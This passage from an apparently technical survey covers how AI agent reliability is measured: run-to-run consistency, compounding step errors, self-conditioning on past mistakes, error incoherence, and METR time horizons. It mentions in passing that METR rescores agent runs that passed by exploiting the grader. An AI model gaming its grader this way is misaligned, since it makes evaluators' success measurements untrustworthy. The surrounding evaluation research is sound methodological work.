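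The result for tools follows partly from the grading, which counted a run as correct only if the agent had called all the required tools. A run that skipped one therefore lowered both the similarity score and the success rate. Hard tasks could also cause both more variation and more failure. A better test would compare runs of the same task to see whether those that follow the agent's usual sequence succeed more often than those that depart from it.

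The evidence that arguments don't matter is weaker still. Six models and 19 tasks make 114 combinations, but the reported correlations and p-values fit a sample of only about 75. At that sample size, the correlation of 0.12 measured for arguments is compatible with a true value from −0.11 to 0.34, a range that includes the 0.32 found for tools. The grading also checked important arguments, such as the recipient of an email, so mistakes in them counted as failures. In customer service, the amount of a refund is an argument, and wrong amounts were the most common violation in the Princeton study.

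Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps, and he recommends monitoring only those. But even the hard tasks took an average of only three tool calls, so runs had few later steps in which to diverge. The study supports trying tool similarity as a simple warning sign on short tasks, but it can't show whether this works for runs with dozens of steps or with real tools, whose outputs change.

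Mehta offers some support from a different task, answering questions that require looking up documents. He measured how well two signals separate success from failure, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Agreement between repeated runs scored 0.65 to 0.74 across three models, while the models' stated confidence scored 0.48 to 0.55. Agreement is therefore the more useful warning of failure, but measuring it takes several runs per question, and it doesn't detect mistakes that an agent makes every time.

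### Is the same path always desirable?

Auditors may want an agent to follow the same path every time, and so may users of coding agents. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a coding agent's work is harder to review and undo when the order of its edits varies between runs.

Critics reply that a good agent should be free to vary its actions. It may need a different approach when a website is down, and trying several approaches may help it find a more efficient one. During training, rewarding an agent for repeating the same actions could discourage the exploration that leads to new strategies.

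Rabanser and colleagues largely accept this. They advise evaluators to leave path consistency out of the score when flexibility is useful and treat it as a diagnostic. Path consistency has a weight of one-ninth in their overall score, so a difference of 0.2 between two agents changes the total by about 0.02. They also suggest letting agents explore during development and then follow a fixed plan once deployed. This would suit routine requests, though an agent would still need permission to leave the plan when something unexpected happens.

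Repeating a task also can't show whether an agent treats different customers alike. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) distinguishes repeating an approach to one task from carrying a strategy over to others. An agent might always check eligibility before refunding one customer's hotel booking and never do so for another's. An auditor checking for a uniform procedure therefore also has to compare runs across similar requests.

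For many uses, the practical solution is to enforce the order of steps only where it matters. The airline can require confirmation before every cancellation but let the agent look up the booking and search for flights in either order. Runs A and B would then pass, and run C would fail.

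## Testing how errors build up step by step

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any single step can still fail most long tasks, because a run of several hundred steps gives it several hundred chances to make one. To study how mistakes accumulate, researchers build artificial tasks whose steps are simple enough for a program to check each one.

### The constant-error model

Suppose each step succeeds with probability q, and a single mistake ruins the task. A task of L steps then succeeds with probability

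q^L

and the length that the agent completes half the time is

L = ln(0.5) / ln(q) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − q)

The agent has even odds of completing a task of about 69 steps at q = 0.99 and 693 steps at q = 0.999. Reaching 80% success requires much shorter tasks, of at most 22 steps at q = 0.99.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this arithmetic. The AI researcher Yann LeCun relied on similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that, by the same formula, small gains in per-step accuracy let an agent complete much longer tasks. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% looks negligible on a benchmark of short tasks, but it doubles the length of task that the agent completes half the time.

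The model makes three assumptions, and each can fail:

- **Errors are independent.** If they cluster in certain runs, more runs finish without a mistake than q^L predicts.
- **The error rate is constant.** If it rises during a run, results on short tasks will make long ones look too easy.
- **The agent never recovers.** This assumption often matters most. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but has a 50% chance of repairing it at each later step. It would then be in a wrong state only about 2% of the time, however long the task.

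Researchers also fit half-lives like this to real tasks, but a fitted curve can't show which assumption failed. To find that out, they need to control the steps.

### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues wanted to separate planning, which is deciding what steps to take, from execution, which is carrying them out. They gave the model a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and reports the running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total is 57. If the next two words are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the total becomes −39. The model only has to execute, because it is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary).

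In the first experiment, seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families received one word per turn and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, its chance would have stayed above 50% until about turn 69.

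To test whether the error rate rose during the run, the researchers scored each turn by whether the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong. This way, one early mistake didn't make every later answer count as a new mistake. Accuracy per turn still fell as the run went on. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, though their first-turn accuracy was already almost perfect.

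Models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they received the numbers directly and kept a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers. The difficulty therefore seems to be keeping the total up to date while doing something else.

### Planting errors in the history

Accuracy might fall because the text gets longer, or because the model's own earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning. To separate the two, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The length was the same each time, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

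Both length and earlier errors lowered accuracy. With an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. The largest models tested without thinking, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but were less accurate after a faulty one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

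But self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B made its first mistake so early, because a model's history contains no mistakes to imitate until it makes one. The effect matters after the first mistake, when it makes an agent less likely to recover. An evaluator can study first mistakes and recovery separately by calculating one error rate from runs that are still free of mistakes and another from runs that already contain one.

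### What thinking changes

Reasoning models behaved differently. At turn 100, the Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were about as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. They also note that the software deletes the thinking from earlier turns, which could weaken those turns' influence on later answers.

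The researchers also noticed that the models' thinking didn't refer back to earlier answers. This suggests that the models added up the whole list again each time, which is possible only because every word is still in the conversation. But an agent that has cancelled the wrong booking can't undo its mistake by recalculating.

Ordinary models such as Gemma3 still made more mistakes after a faulty history when the researchers asked them to reason step by step and included written reasoning in the history. This is hard to test cleanly because changing an old answer without changing the reasoning above it creates a contradiction, so the researchers had to generate the flawed reasoning with a program.

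Thinking also increased how many words a model could handle in a single response. For each model, the researchers searched for the longest list that it summed correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column shows the error rate which that length implies under the constant-error model.

| Model | Longest list | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 |
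| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, managed more than 100 words, while DeepSeek-V3, its non-thinking counterpart, couldn't get past six when it had to answer directly. These lengths are approximate because the researchers took only 20 to 50 samples per frontier model. All these models are from 2025. The implied error rates are also calculated as if each word were a separate step, although a reasoning model may check its work before it answers.

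A single "number of steps" can mislead even on this task. When Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of words fixed and varied how many came in each turn, Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma3-12B did worst in the middle of the range. The number of steps an agent can complete in one response therefore doesn't show how many turns it can complete.

### Self-checking and a shorter history

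Sinha and colleagues told the models to check their previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. The Gemma3 models, which reasoned step by step, improved at first. But the checking used up their context window (the amount of text a model can read at once), and accuracy then collapsed sooner than it had without checking. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

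Majority voting helped only a little. The researchers had Gemma3-12B answer each turn several times and kept the most common answer. This used about as many tokens as having the model reason step by step, but performed much worse.

Showing the model only its most recent turns worked much better, and the shorter the window, the more steps the model completed. But the running sum is ideal for this method, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. An airline agent that sees only recent turns might forget that the customer has already refused a voucher.

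### A ledger with several things to track

A running sum mixes lookup, arithmetic and memory in one answer. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) designed a 400-step task that scores such components separately. At each step, the model receives a record with a short code, two numbers and a random token. It replies with a count of the records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the token. If the code has appeared before, it must report a duplicate instead. The model's answers, including its mistakes, stay in its history.

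For each component, Serval measured the hazard, the chance of an error at a given step among runs that haven't yet made that kind of error. The number of error-free runs falls even when the hazard is constant, so just plotting that number would not show whether the hazard is rising. At a constant hazard of 0.4% per step, only about a fifth of runs would get through 400 steps without an error.

The main tests used Qwen3-8B without thinking, with 20 runs on each of two machines. The model never got the counter wrong in 16,000 steps. On the first machine, its errors in copying codes and adding numbers stayed roughly constant at 0.37% to 0.49% per step, although the data can't rule out a moderate rise. Its errors in recognising duplicates on that machine rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

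The later steps were harder because the model had more codes to remember, so that rise doesn't mean it got worse at the same job. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed it about as often in both halves. The extra errors came from codes last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could only occur late in the run, and from new codes that the model wrongly called duplicates. The same thing can happen in real work, so an evaluator who sees errors rise should check whether the late steps resemble the early ones.

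### Added text and the lost count

Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant instructions and made-up codes before each record. Only the current record's block appeared in the prompt, making it about 14% longer around step 100. The counter, which had been perfect, failed in all 20 runs on both machines. Errors in copying and adding did not clearly increase.

On the second machine, 63% of all lines had a wrong count, but the chance of a first counter error was only 0.7% per step. At a constant error rate, the typical first error would come at about step 97, and the observed median was step 114. The share of wrong lines was so high because the model treated its last count as correct and kept adding 1 to it, so a single mistake carried over into later lines. This differs from self-conditioning, in which old mistakes make new ones more likely.

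Serval confirmed this by changing one of the model's past answers around step 100 so that the count was 10 too high. All 20 runs carried the wrong count forward. When each later message began with the correct count, all 20 returned to it within two steps.

The reminder also kept the count correct when the irrelevant block was present. Over 200 steps, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs with the block alone, in 19 of 20 with the block and neutral text as long as the reminder, and in none with the block and the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of 15 runs that received one, eight returned to the correct count for at least five steps, but four of those later lost it again.

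Listing the codes already seen reduced duplicate errors, but it broke the counter in every run. Developers who add retrieved documents or memories to an agent's prompt should therefore check whether the added text harms other parts of its work. If a task depends on a count or status, the scaffold can track it and show it to the model at each step. Serval's reminders were always correct because the test software had the right answer, and a real scaffold would need an equally reliable source.

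These results come mostly from one small model, run without thinking, on a task written in French. The counter also goes up by only 1 at each step, which may be why it stayed accurate without the added text when Sinha and colleagues' running sum did not.

### Systematic and random error

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits error into two parts to measure whether an agent would make the same mistakes again, which counting mistakes doesn't show. The paper, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines whether future AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically.

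For programming tasks, they record which of a task's unit tests pass in each run. If the agent passes a test with probability p, then

error = 1 − p

systematic part = (1 − p)²

random part = p(1 − p)

The two parts add up to the error. Hägele and colleagues sum each part over a set of tasks and divide the random part by the total error. They call this share "error-incoherence". For multiple-choice questions, they use a similar split based on the answer probabilities.

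On a single test with success probability p, the random share is p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which simplifies to p. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task has a random share of 0.6, while one that always solves the same six tasks in ten and always fails the other four has a share of 0. An agent that improves from 20% to 60% on every task triples its random share while halving its errors. The measure describes only the failures that remain, so it should be reported with the total error.

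If we apply the formula to whole tasks, Devstral-2's results on SWE-bench Verified imply an average p(1 − p) of about 0.06 and an error of 0.365, so only about a sixth of its error was random.

### Longer runs and more random failures

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 samples per question or task. They grouped questions by how long a model reasoned on average, and programming tasks by how many actions it took. The random share of error rose with length on science questions, programming tasks and most questions about AI safety. They describe this as their most robust finding.

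One commenter on LessWrong called the finding trivial, since harder tasks naturally bring more mistakes. The formula doesn't support this for programming tasks, because a harder test has a lower p, which on its own lowers the random share. If the share rises on long tasks, more of the error there must come from tests the agent sometimes passes rather than tests it always fails.

Long tasks differ from short ones in ways other than length, so the researchers split each task's runs at the median length. The longer runs had a higher random share, even though both halves had similar scores. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* argues that the questions could still explain this, because a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer choices than a short one, whichever model writes it. That is plausible for multiple-choice questions but harder to apply to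 code that has to pass tests.

Another of their experiments gives a stronger reason to doubt that length itself causes the randomness. When they gave the models larger reasoning budgets, the random share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If extra reasoning made failures more random, the share should have risen. Instead, when a run becomes long on its own, it may be because the model got confused and kept changing course. If so, an unusually long run is a warning sign for evaluators, but capping its length might not help.

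In the programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues also stopped any run that reached 250 messages or an hour and scored it as if the agent had left the code unchanged. Long tasks probably hit these limits more often, so the cut-off may cause some of the variation between runs on long tasks.

### The dispute over model size

The relationship with model size is much less clear. On general-knowledge tests, larger Qwen3 models had a lower random share of error on easy questions and a similar or higher one on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models learned to imitate a program that searches step by step for a function's minimum. As the size of these models increased, their systematic error fell faster than their random error.

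RobertM, in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* (2026), accepts that the random share grows with task length but disputes the claims about model size. By his count, most of the comparisons show the share staying the same or falling in larger models. He also objects to the word "incoherence", because a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. A very capable model could have a random share near 1 because it makes almost no systematic errors, and that would be little evidence of whether it can pursue a goal.

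The researchers conceded part of this. One wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and call its relationship with intelligence inconsistent. They still maintain that larger models don't reliably make more consistent errors, and their data supports this. Their suggestion that future failures may look like industrial accidents is more speculative, because it extrapolates from tasks with known answers to systems whose goals are harder to check.

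*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes the more practical criticism that random errors can have three causes, which need different remedies. The model may have lost track of something it read earlier, it may never have looked for the information, or it may have had everything it needed and chosen badly. The post proposes repeating the relevant information just before the decision and, separately, giving the model an explicit way to ask for more. Failures that remain after both changes are of the third kind. Nobody has yet run this test on the paper's data, though Serval's reminders show that repeating information can work.

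### From artificial tasks to real work

Artificial tasks are good for establishing causes. The running-sum task provides the plan and the knowledge, so a failure must come from execution. Researchers also control the history, so they can show that errors in it cause more errors. But the numbers don't carry over to real tasks, where steps differ in difficulty, several plans may be correct, and an agent can often notice and repair a mistake. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on long real tasks.

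They looked for self-conditioning in other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They judged that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. These figures depend on how they read the notes, since an agent that keeps repeating a failed search may be copying its mistakes or may just be unable to come up with another approach.

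In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) stopped ALFWorld runs partway through, inserted one to three failed actions that had changed nothing in the world, and continued the runs from the same point with the same number of actions left. Three such failures lowered success by 8 to 9 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length lowered it by almost 6, so about two-thirds of the drop came from the extra text. Across all their comparisons, the failures lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. Self-conditioning therefore seems to occur in agent tasks, but its effect there is modest. In runs without any intervention, success was 40% with no failed actions and 7% when failures filled at least 40% of the history, though most of that difference probably reflects harder tasks.

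In the same study, deleting failed actions from the history improved success. That is safe when the action changed nothing, as in these tests, but many real mistakes change the environment. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, paused agents that had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan. Rewriting the history to show the right value, while the wrong one stayed saved, lowered the share of remaining items the agent got right from 50% to 44%. Adding a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised the share to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

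Recovery also depends on whether the agent gets any signal that it has made a mistake. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival world, most agents eventually got past errors that the environment reported, often after much trial and error. They were worse at remembering details when no error message prompted them. Silent mistakes can be common. In the tasks from which Pakhomov and colleagues took their frozen states, agents declared 1,074 runs finished, but in 393 of them the environment still held a wrong value that the environment itself had confirmed as saved. The no-recovery assumption fits such mistakes much better than it fits a failed command that returns an error.

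An evaluator can test how a particular agent responds to errors by saving a run and its environment halfway through, then continuing it many times in each of four versions: unchanged, with a failed action added, with neutral text of the same length added, and with a real mistake left in the environment. Comparing the failed-action and neutral-text versions isolates the effect of seeing a failure. The version with a real mistake shows how often the agent finds and fixes a mistake that still affects the task.

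## Measuring how success falls as tasks take longer

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, because real work doesn't come in identical steps that a program can count. It then finds the length at which an agent's success rate drops to 50% or 80%.

### METR's time horizon

METR's suite of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks ranges from quick look-ups to projects that take a person about 30 hours. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. One very slow attempt distorts this mean less than it would an ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks had no usable times, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

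The agent then gets the same instructions and makes six runs at each task. Reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting the grader and rescore them. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the agent's general ability, and β is how steeply success falls each time task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the task length at which p is 50%, or 2^(α/β) minutes. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

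The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent spends working. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The people in METR's tests start without any background on the project, so a two-hour task is one a new hire or contractor could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code would probably be quicker.

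The table gives METR's figures for two models from 2025, as quoted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By March 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that the interval is so wide because the task suite is nearly saturated, meaning that the best models can solve most of it. She adds that estimates for the latest models are also noisier because the suite has few very long tasks, and the times humans need for those tasks are more often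 guesses.

Estimating the position of a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left that could show where its success ends. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, the number that take eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, which is still not many. Since May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

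Errors in the human times also make any single horizon less trustworthy than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating those times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

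### Why an 80% horizon isn't 80% consistency

An agent with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes might solve each 25-minute task in 80% of its runs, or it might always solve four such tasks out of five and never solve the fifth. METR's curve would look the same in both cases, but pass^4 would be 41% in the first and 80% in the second.

GPT-5 was somewhere in between. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with the about 60% expected if every task of a given length had the success rate on the fitted curve.

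The time horizon predicts what share of a mix of new tasks will succeed. It is a poor guide to any single task, so someone who needs one particular 25-minute task done every day should measure that task's success rate directly. To see how consistency changes with task length, an evaluator can use the existing runs to plot pass^k for each band of lengths.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and the result would depend heavily on any that were broken. If a faulty grader marks correct work as failed on one short task in a hundred, even a perfect agent scores only 99%. METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, but it hasn't measured this.

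### A constant failure rate per minute

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler rule, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. This is the per-step formula from the running-sum experiments, with minutes in place of steps. Success then halves with every additional h minutes:

success on a task of t minutes = 2^(−t/h)

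The half-life h is the 50% horizon, and it determines the whole curve. The 80% horizon must be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8. The 90% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. An agent with a half-life of two hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of under two minutes.

Under this rule, succeeding k times in a row is also as likely as succeeding once at a task k times as long, since (2^(−t/h))^k equals 2^(−kt/h). If this were right, researchers could estimate how often an agent succeeds at very long tasks by running short ones and multiplying their success rates, without having to build the long tasks.

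### How well the half-life fits

The measured ratios, 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.22 for o3, are well below 0.32. For GPT-5, the next table compares the half-life rule with the logistic curve that passes through that model's two published horizons.

| Human time | Half-life rule | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 25 min | 88% | 80% |
| 2 h 17 min | 50% | 50% |
| 4 h 34 min | 25% | 36% |
| 9 h 8 min | 6% | 24% |

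GPT-5 fails more often on short tasks than the rule predicts and, if the curve is reliable for long tasks, succeeds more often on those. METR's choice of a logistic curve doesn't explain the difference. A logistic curve that matches the half-life curve's height and slope at the 50% point would give a ratio of 0.37, which is even further from the measured values.

Multiplying success rates to predict several successes in a row also works badly. GPT-5 has an 80% chance of completing a 25-minute task, so the rule gives it a 33% chance of completing five different ones in a row. Yet it has a 50% chance of completing a single task longer than all five combined. For repeated runs of the same task at the 50% horizon, the rule gives six successes in six runs a probability of 1.6%, but GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks near that length.

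However, a low ratio can occur even if the failure rate stays constant during each task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes, the other half have a half-life of four hours, and each task follows Ord's rule exactly. Averaged over both kinds, the 50% horizon is 45 minutes and the 80% horizon is 10 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The ratios do rule out a single half-life for all tasks, which was the assumption that made the rule convenient.

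Later work has questioned whether any smooth curve of this kind fits. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got a 50% horizon of 59 minutes even though it solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long. It solved none between two and four hours, and those failures lowered the whole logistic curve.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this more systematically. They used the results of all 26 models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI, then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to the time humans take. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for the models regardless of how long they took people. Under Ord's rule, by contrast, the success rate of an agent with a half-life of 10 minutes should fall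 from 87% at 2 minutes to about 13% at 30 minutes.

On tasks not used for fitting, their method predicted success better than a logistic baseline on all 12 of their measures, although some of the differences were small. For anyone reading the chart, it implies that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The relationship may not stay straight for tasks longer than those METR has tested.

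### Ten models on 396 tasks

METR's suite is mostly software work. *Beyond pass@1*, by Khanal, Tao and Zhou, compares three kinds of work at four lengths: up to 5 minutes of human time, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and over two hours. There are 33 tasks for each combination of kind and length. The researchers planned to run each of ten open models three times on each task in each of two scaffolds, and completed 23,392 runs. They estimated the human times and checked a sample by doing those tasks themselves, so the lengths are rougher than METR's.

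The study introduces several measures. It defines the **reliability decay curve** as pass^k for each length group, though the published curves show pass@1. The **graceful degradation score** gives partial credit. Each task has three to six subtasks whose weights add up to 1, and a run's score is the total weight of the subtasks it got right. A task about a slow database query, for example, gives 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a fix that reduces the number of queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. The **meltdown onset point** is meant to detect when an agent's actions become erratic.

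These are the partial-credit scores, averaged over the ten models in the simpler scaffold:

| Kind of work | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Success falls sharply as software tasks get longer but hardly changes for document tasks. One likely reason is that the time a person takes is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Individual models are also weak at particular kinds of task. Across the two longer groups combined, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 68% of web-research runs and 12% of software runs, so a single decay curve would describe neither kind of task.

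The **variance amplification factor** is the variance of success rates across long tasks divided by the variance across short ones. In the results, "long" covers the two longer groups of tasks and "short" the two shorter groups. The factor was between 2.37 and 2.60 for the four best models and 1.26 or less for the others. Khanal and colleagues consider a high factor a sign of capability and advise choosing models that have both a high factor and a high success rate on long tasks.

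That is bad advice, because the factor adds very little information to the success rates. When each result is either success or failure, an average success rate of m goes with a variance of at most m(1 − m), which is largest at 50%. This maximum rises when a model falls from 91% to 73% and shrinks when a model falls from 18% to 5%. Putting each model's two averages into the formula gives 2.35 for GLM-4.5 Air and 1.26 for Qwen3 32B, close to the published factors of 2.37 and 1.26. An agent that became nearly perfect on long tasks would therefore get a low factor. The factor also measures differences between tasks, not between repeated runs of the same task, so it isn't a measure of consistency.

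The second scaffold gave the agents a notepad whose contents appeared in every prompt. It never clearly raised partial credit on the two groups of longer tasks, and for Kimi K2.5 it lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.71.

### Does reliability fall faster than task length?

Khanal and colleagues claim that success falls faster on longer tasks than success on short tasks would predict. They treat a 30-to-120-minute task as four short tasks in a row, so a model that solves short tasks with probability p should solve the longer one with probability p⁴. For Qwen3 30B, this predicts a success rate of 33%, but the measured rate was 22%. They treat a 5-to-30-minute task as two short tasks, which predicts 29% for Mistral Nemo, but the measured rate was 12%.

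The paper works through this calculation for only those two models. The same calculation for all ten gives different results. In the 30-to-120-minute group, eight of the ten do better than predicted, and average success is 50.5% against a predicted 45.6%. In the 5-to-30-minute group, the average is slightly lower than predicted, at 59.8% against 62.1%. Average success doesn't fall any further beyond two hours.

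Four is also a low multiplier, because a task of at least 30 minutes is at least six times as long as one of 5 minutes or less, and a task of over two hours is at least 24 times as long. DeepSeek V3 solved 92.9% of the short tasks. At a constant failure rate, it would solve a task 24 times as long 17% of the time, but it solved 79.8% of the longest tasks. When task length is measured by the time a human needs, success in this study mostly fell more slowly than a constant failure rate predicts, which agrees with the METR ratios. Measuring length by the agents' steps might give a different result, because steps grow more slowly than human time for some kinds of work.

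Correlated errors alone don't explain why success would fall faster than the constant-rate formula predicts. Khanal and colleagues suggest this explanation because a confused agent tends to stay confused. But if errors cluster without becoming more frequent, more runs are free of mistakes, so success can fall faster than the formula predicts only if the error rate also rises.

Their advice to split long tasks into short ones needs the same care. They estimate that splitting would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8% to 92.9%, its rate on short tasks. But if a long task becomes three short ones that must all succeed, the chance of completing the whole task is 0.929³, or about 80%, roughly the same as without splitting. Splitting helps if something checks each part and lets the agent retry the ones that failed.

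Some of the measured fall may also come from the test software, which stopped a run after a fixed number of steps, after 120,000 input tokens, or when the agent repeated the same call three times within six steps. Long tasks are likely to reach the first two limits more often. In an early trial, models on free accounts used up their daily quota on the short tasks before reaching the long ones, which inflated their apparent success by up to 15%. Running the tasks in random order and publishing the share of planned runs completed at each length would expose missing runs like these.

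### Fitting a Markov chain to the steps of a run

A decay curve built from task lengths uses only the final result of each run, whereas *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (April 2026) also uses the steps leading to it. Its software sorts the steps into a few states, such as planning, reading a tool result or retrying after an error, and counts how often each state leads to each of the others, to success or to failure. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one.

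The chain gives the probability that the agent has succeeded within T steps, where T is the interaction budget, the largest number of steps it may take in a run:

R(T) = s (I + Q + Q² + … + Q^(T−1)) r

The row vector s gives the probability that a run starts in each working state, the matrix Q gives the probabilities of moving between working states, and the column vector r gives the probability of moving directly from each working state to success. Each term in the sum is the probability of succeeding at a particular step. With no limit on steps, the sum becomes s (I − Q)⁻¹ r, where I is the identity matrix.

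Suppose an agent has a single working state and, at every step, a 12% chance of finishing successfully, a 3% chance of failing for good and an 85% chance of carrying on. With no step limit, it succeeds 80% of the time (0.12/0.15). It succeeds within 10 steps 64% of the time and within 20 steps 77% of the time. To calculate pass@k and pass^k, the evaluator replaces p in their usual formulas with R(T), the probability of success within T steps. With a budget of 10 steps, pass@3 is 95% and pass^3 is 27%. The evaluator can calculate all three scores for any budget up to the longest in the data without running the agent again.

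The paper also calls R(T) a reliability decay curve, although it rises with T. R(T) describes success on the same tasks when the agent is allowed more steps, while the curve in *Beyond pass@1* describes success on different, longer tasks. Doubling the step budget in the chain therefore can't show how the agent would do on tasks twice as long.

The software checks the fit in two ways. It uses the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, to compare the chain with one in which the next state depends on the last two states. If the second chain scores better, the simple chain isn't good enough. The software also runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the predicted and observed distributions of the number of steps to success. The researchers fitted each chain on half of the runs and tested it on the other half. In seven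 test settings, R(T) stayed within 0.053 of the measured curve.

Those settings were controlled and built for the study, and the method has not yet been tested on raw runs from SWE-bench or τ-bench. Passing the test is weak evidence when there are few runs, because a small sample can't reveal a moderate misfit. When a check fails, the researchers recommend splitting the runs into segments. A rise in the error rate during a run, such as Sinha and colleagues found, would break the assumption that the probabilities stay fixed.

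Pooling tasks causes a more basic problem. A chain fitted to runs of many tasks gives one average R(T), and raising that average to the power k understates pass^k when success rates differ between tasks. For GPT-5 near its 50% horizon, the estimate would be 1.6% when the correct figure is about a third. An evaluator who wants pass^k from a chain should fit one to each task, or at least to each group of tasks with similar success rates, which takes many more runs.

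### Longer tasks are also harder in other ways

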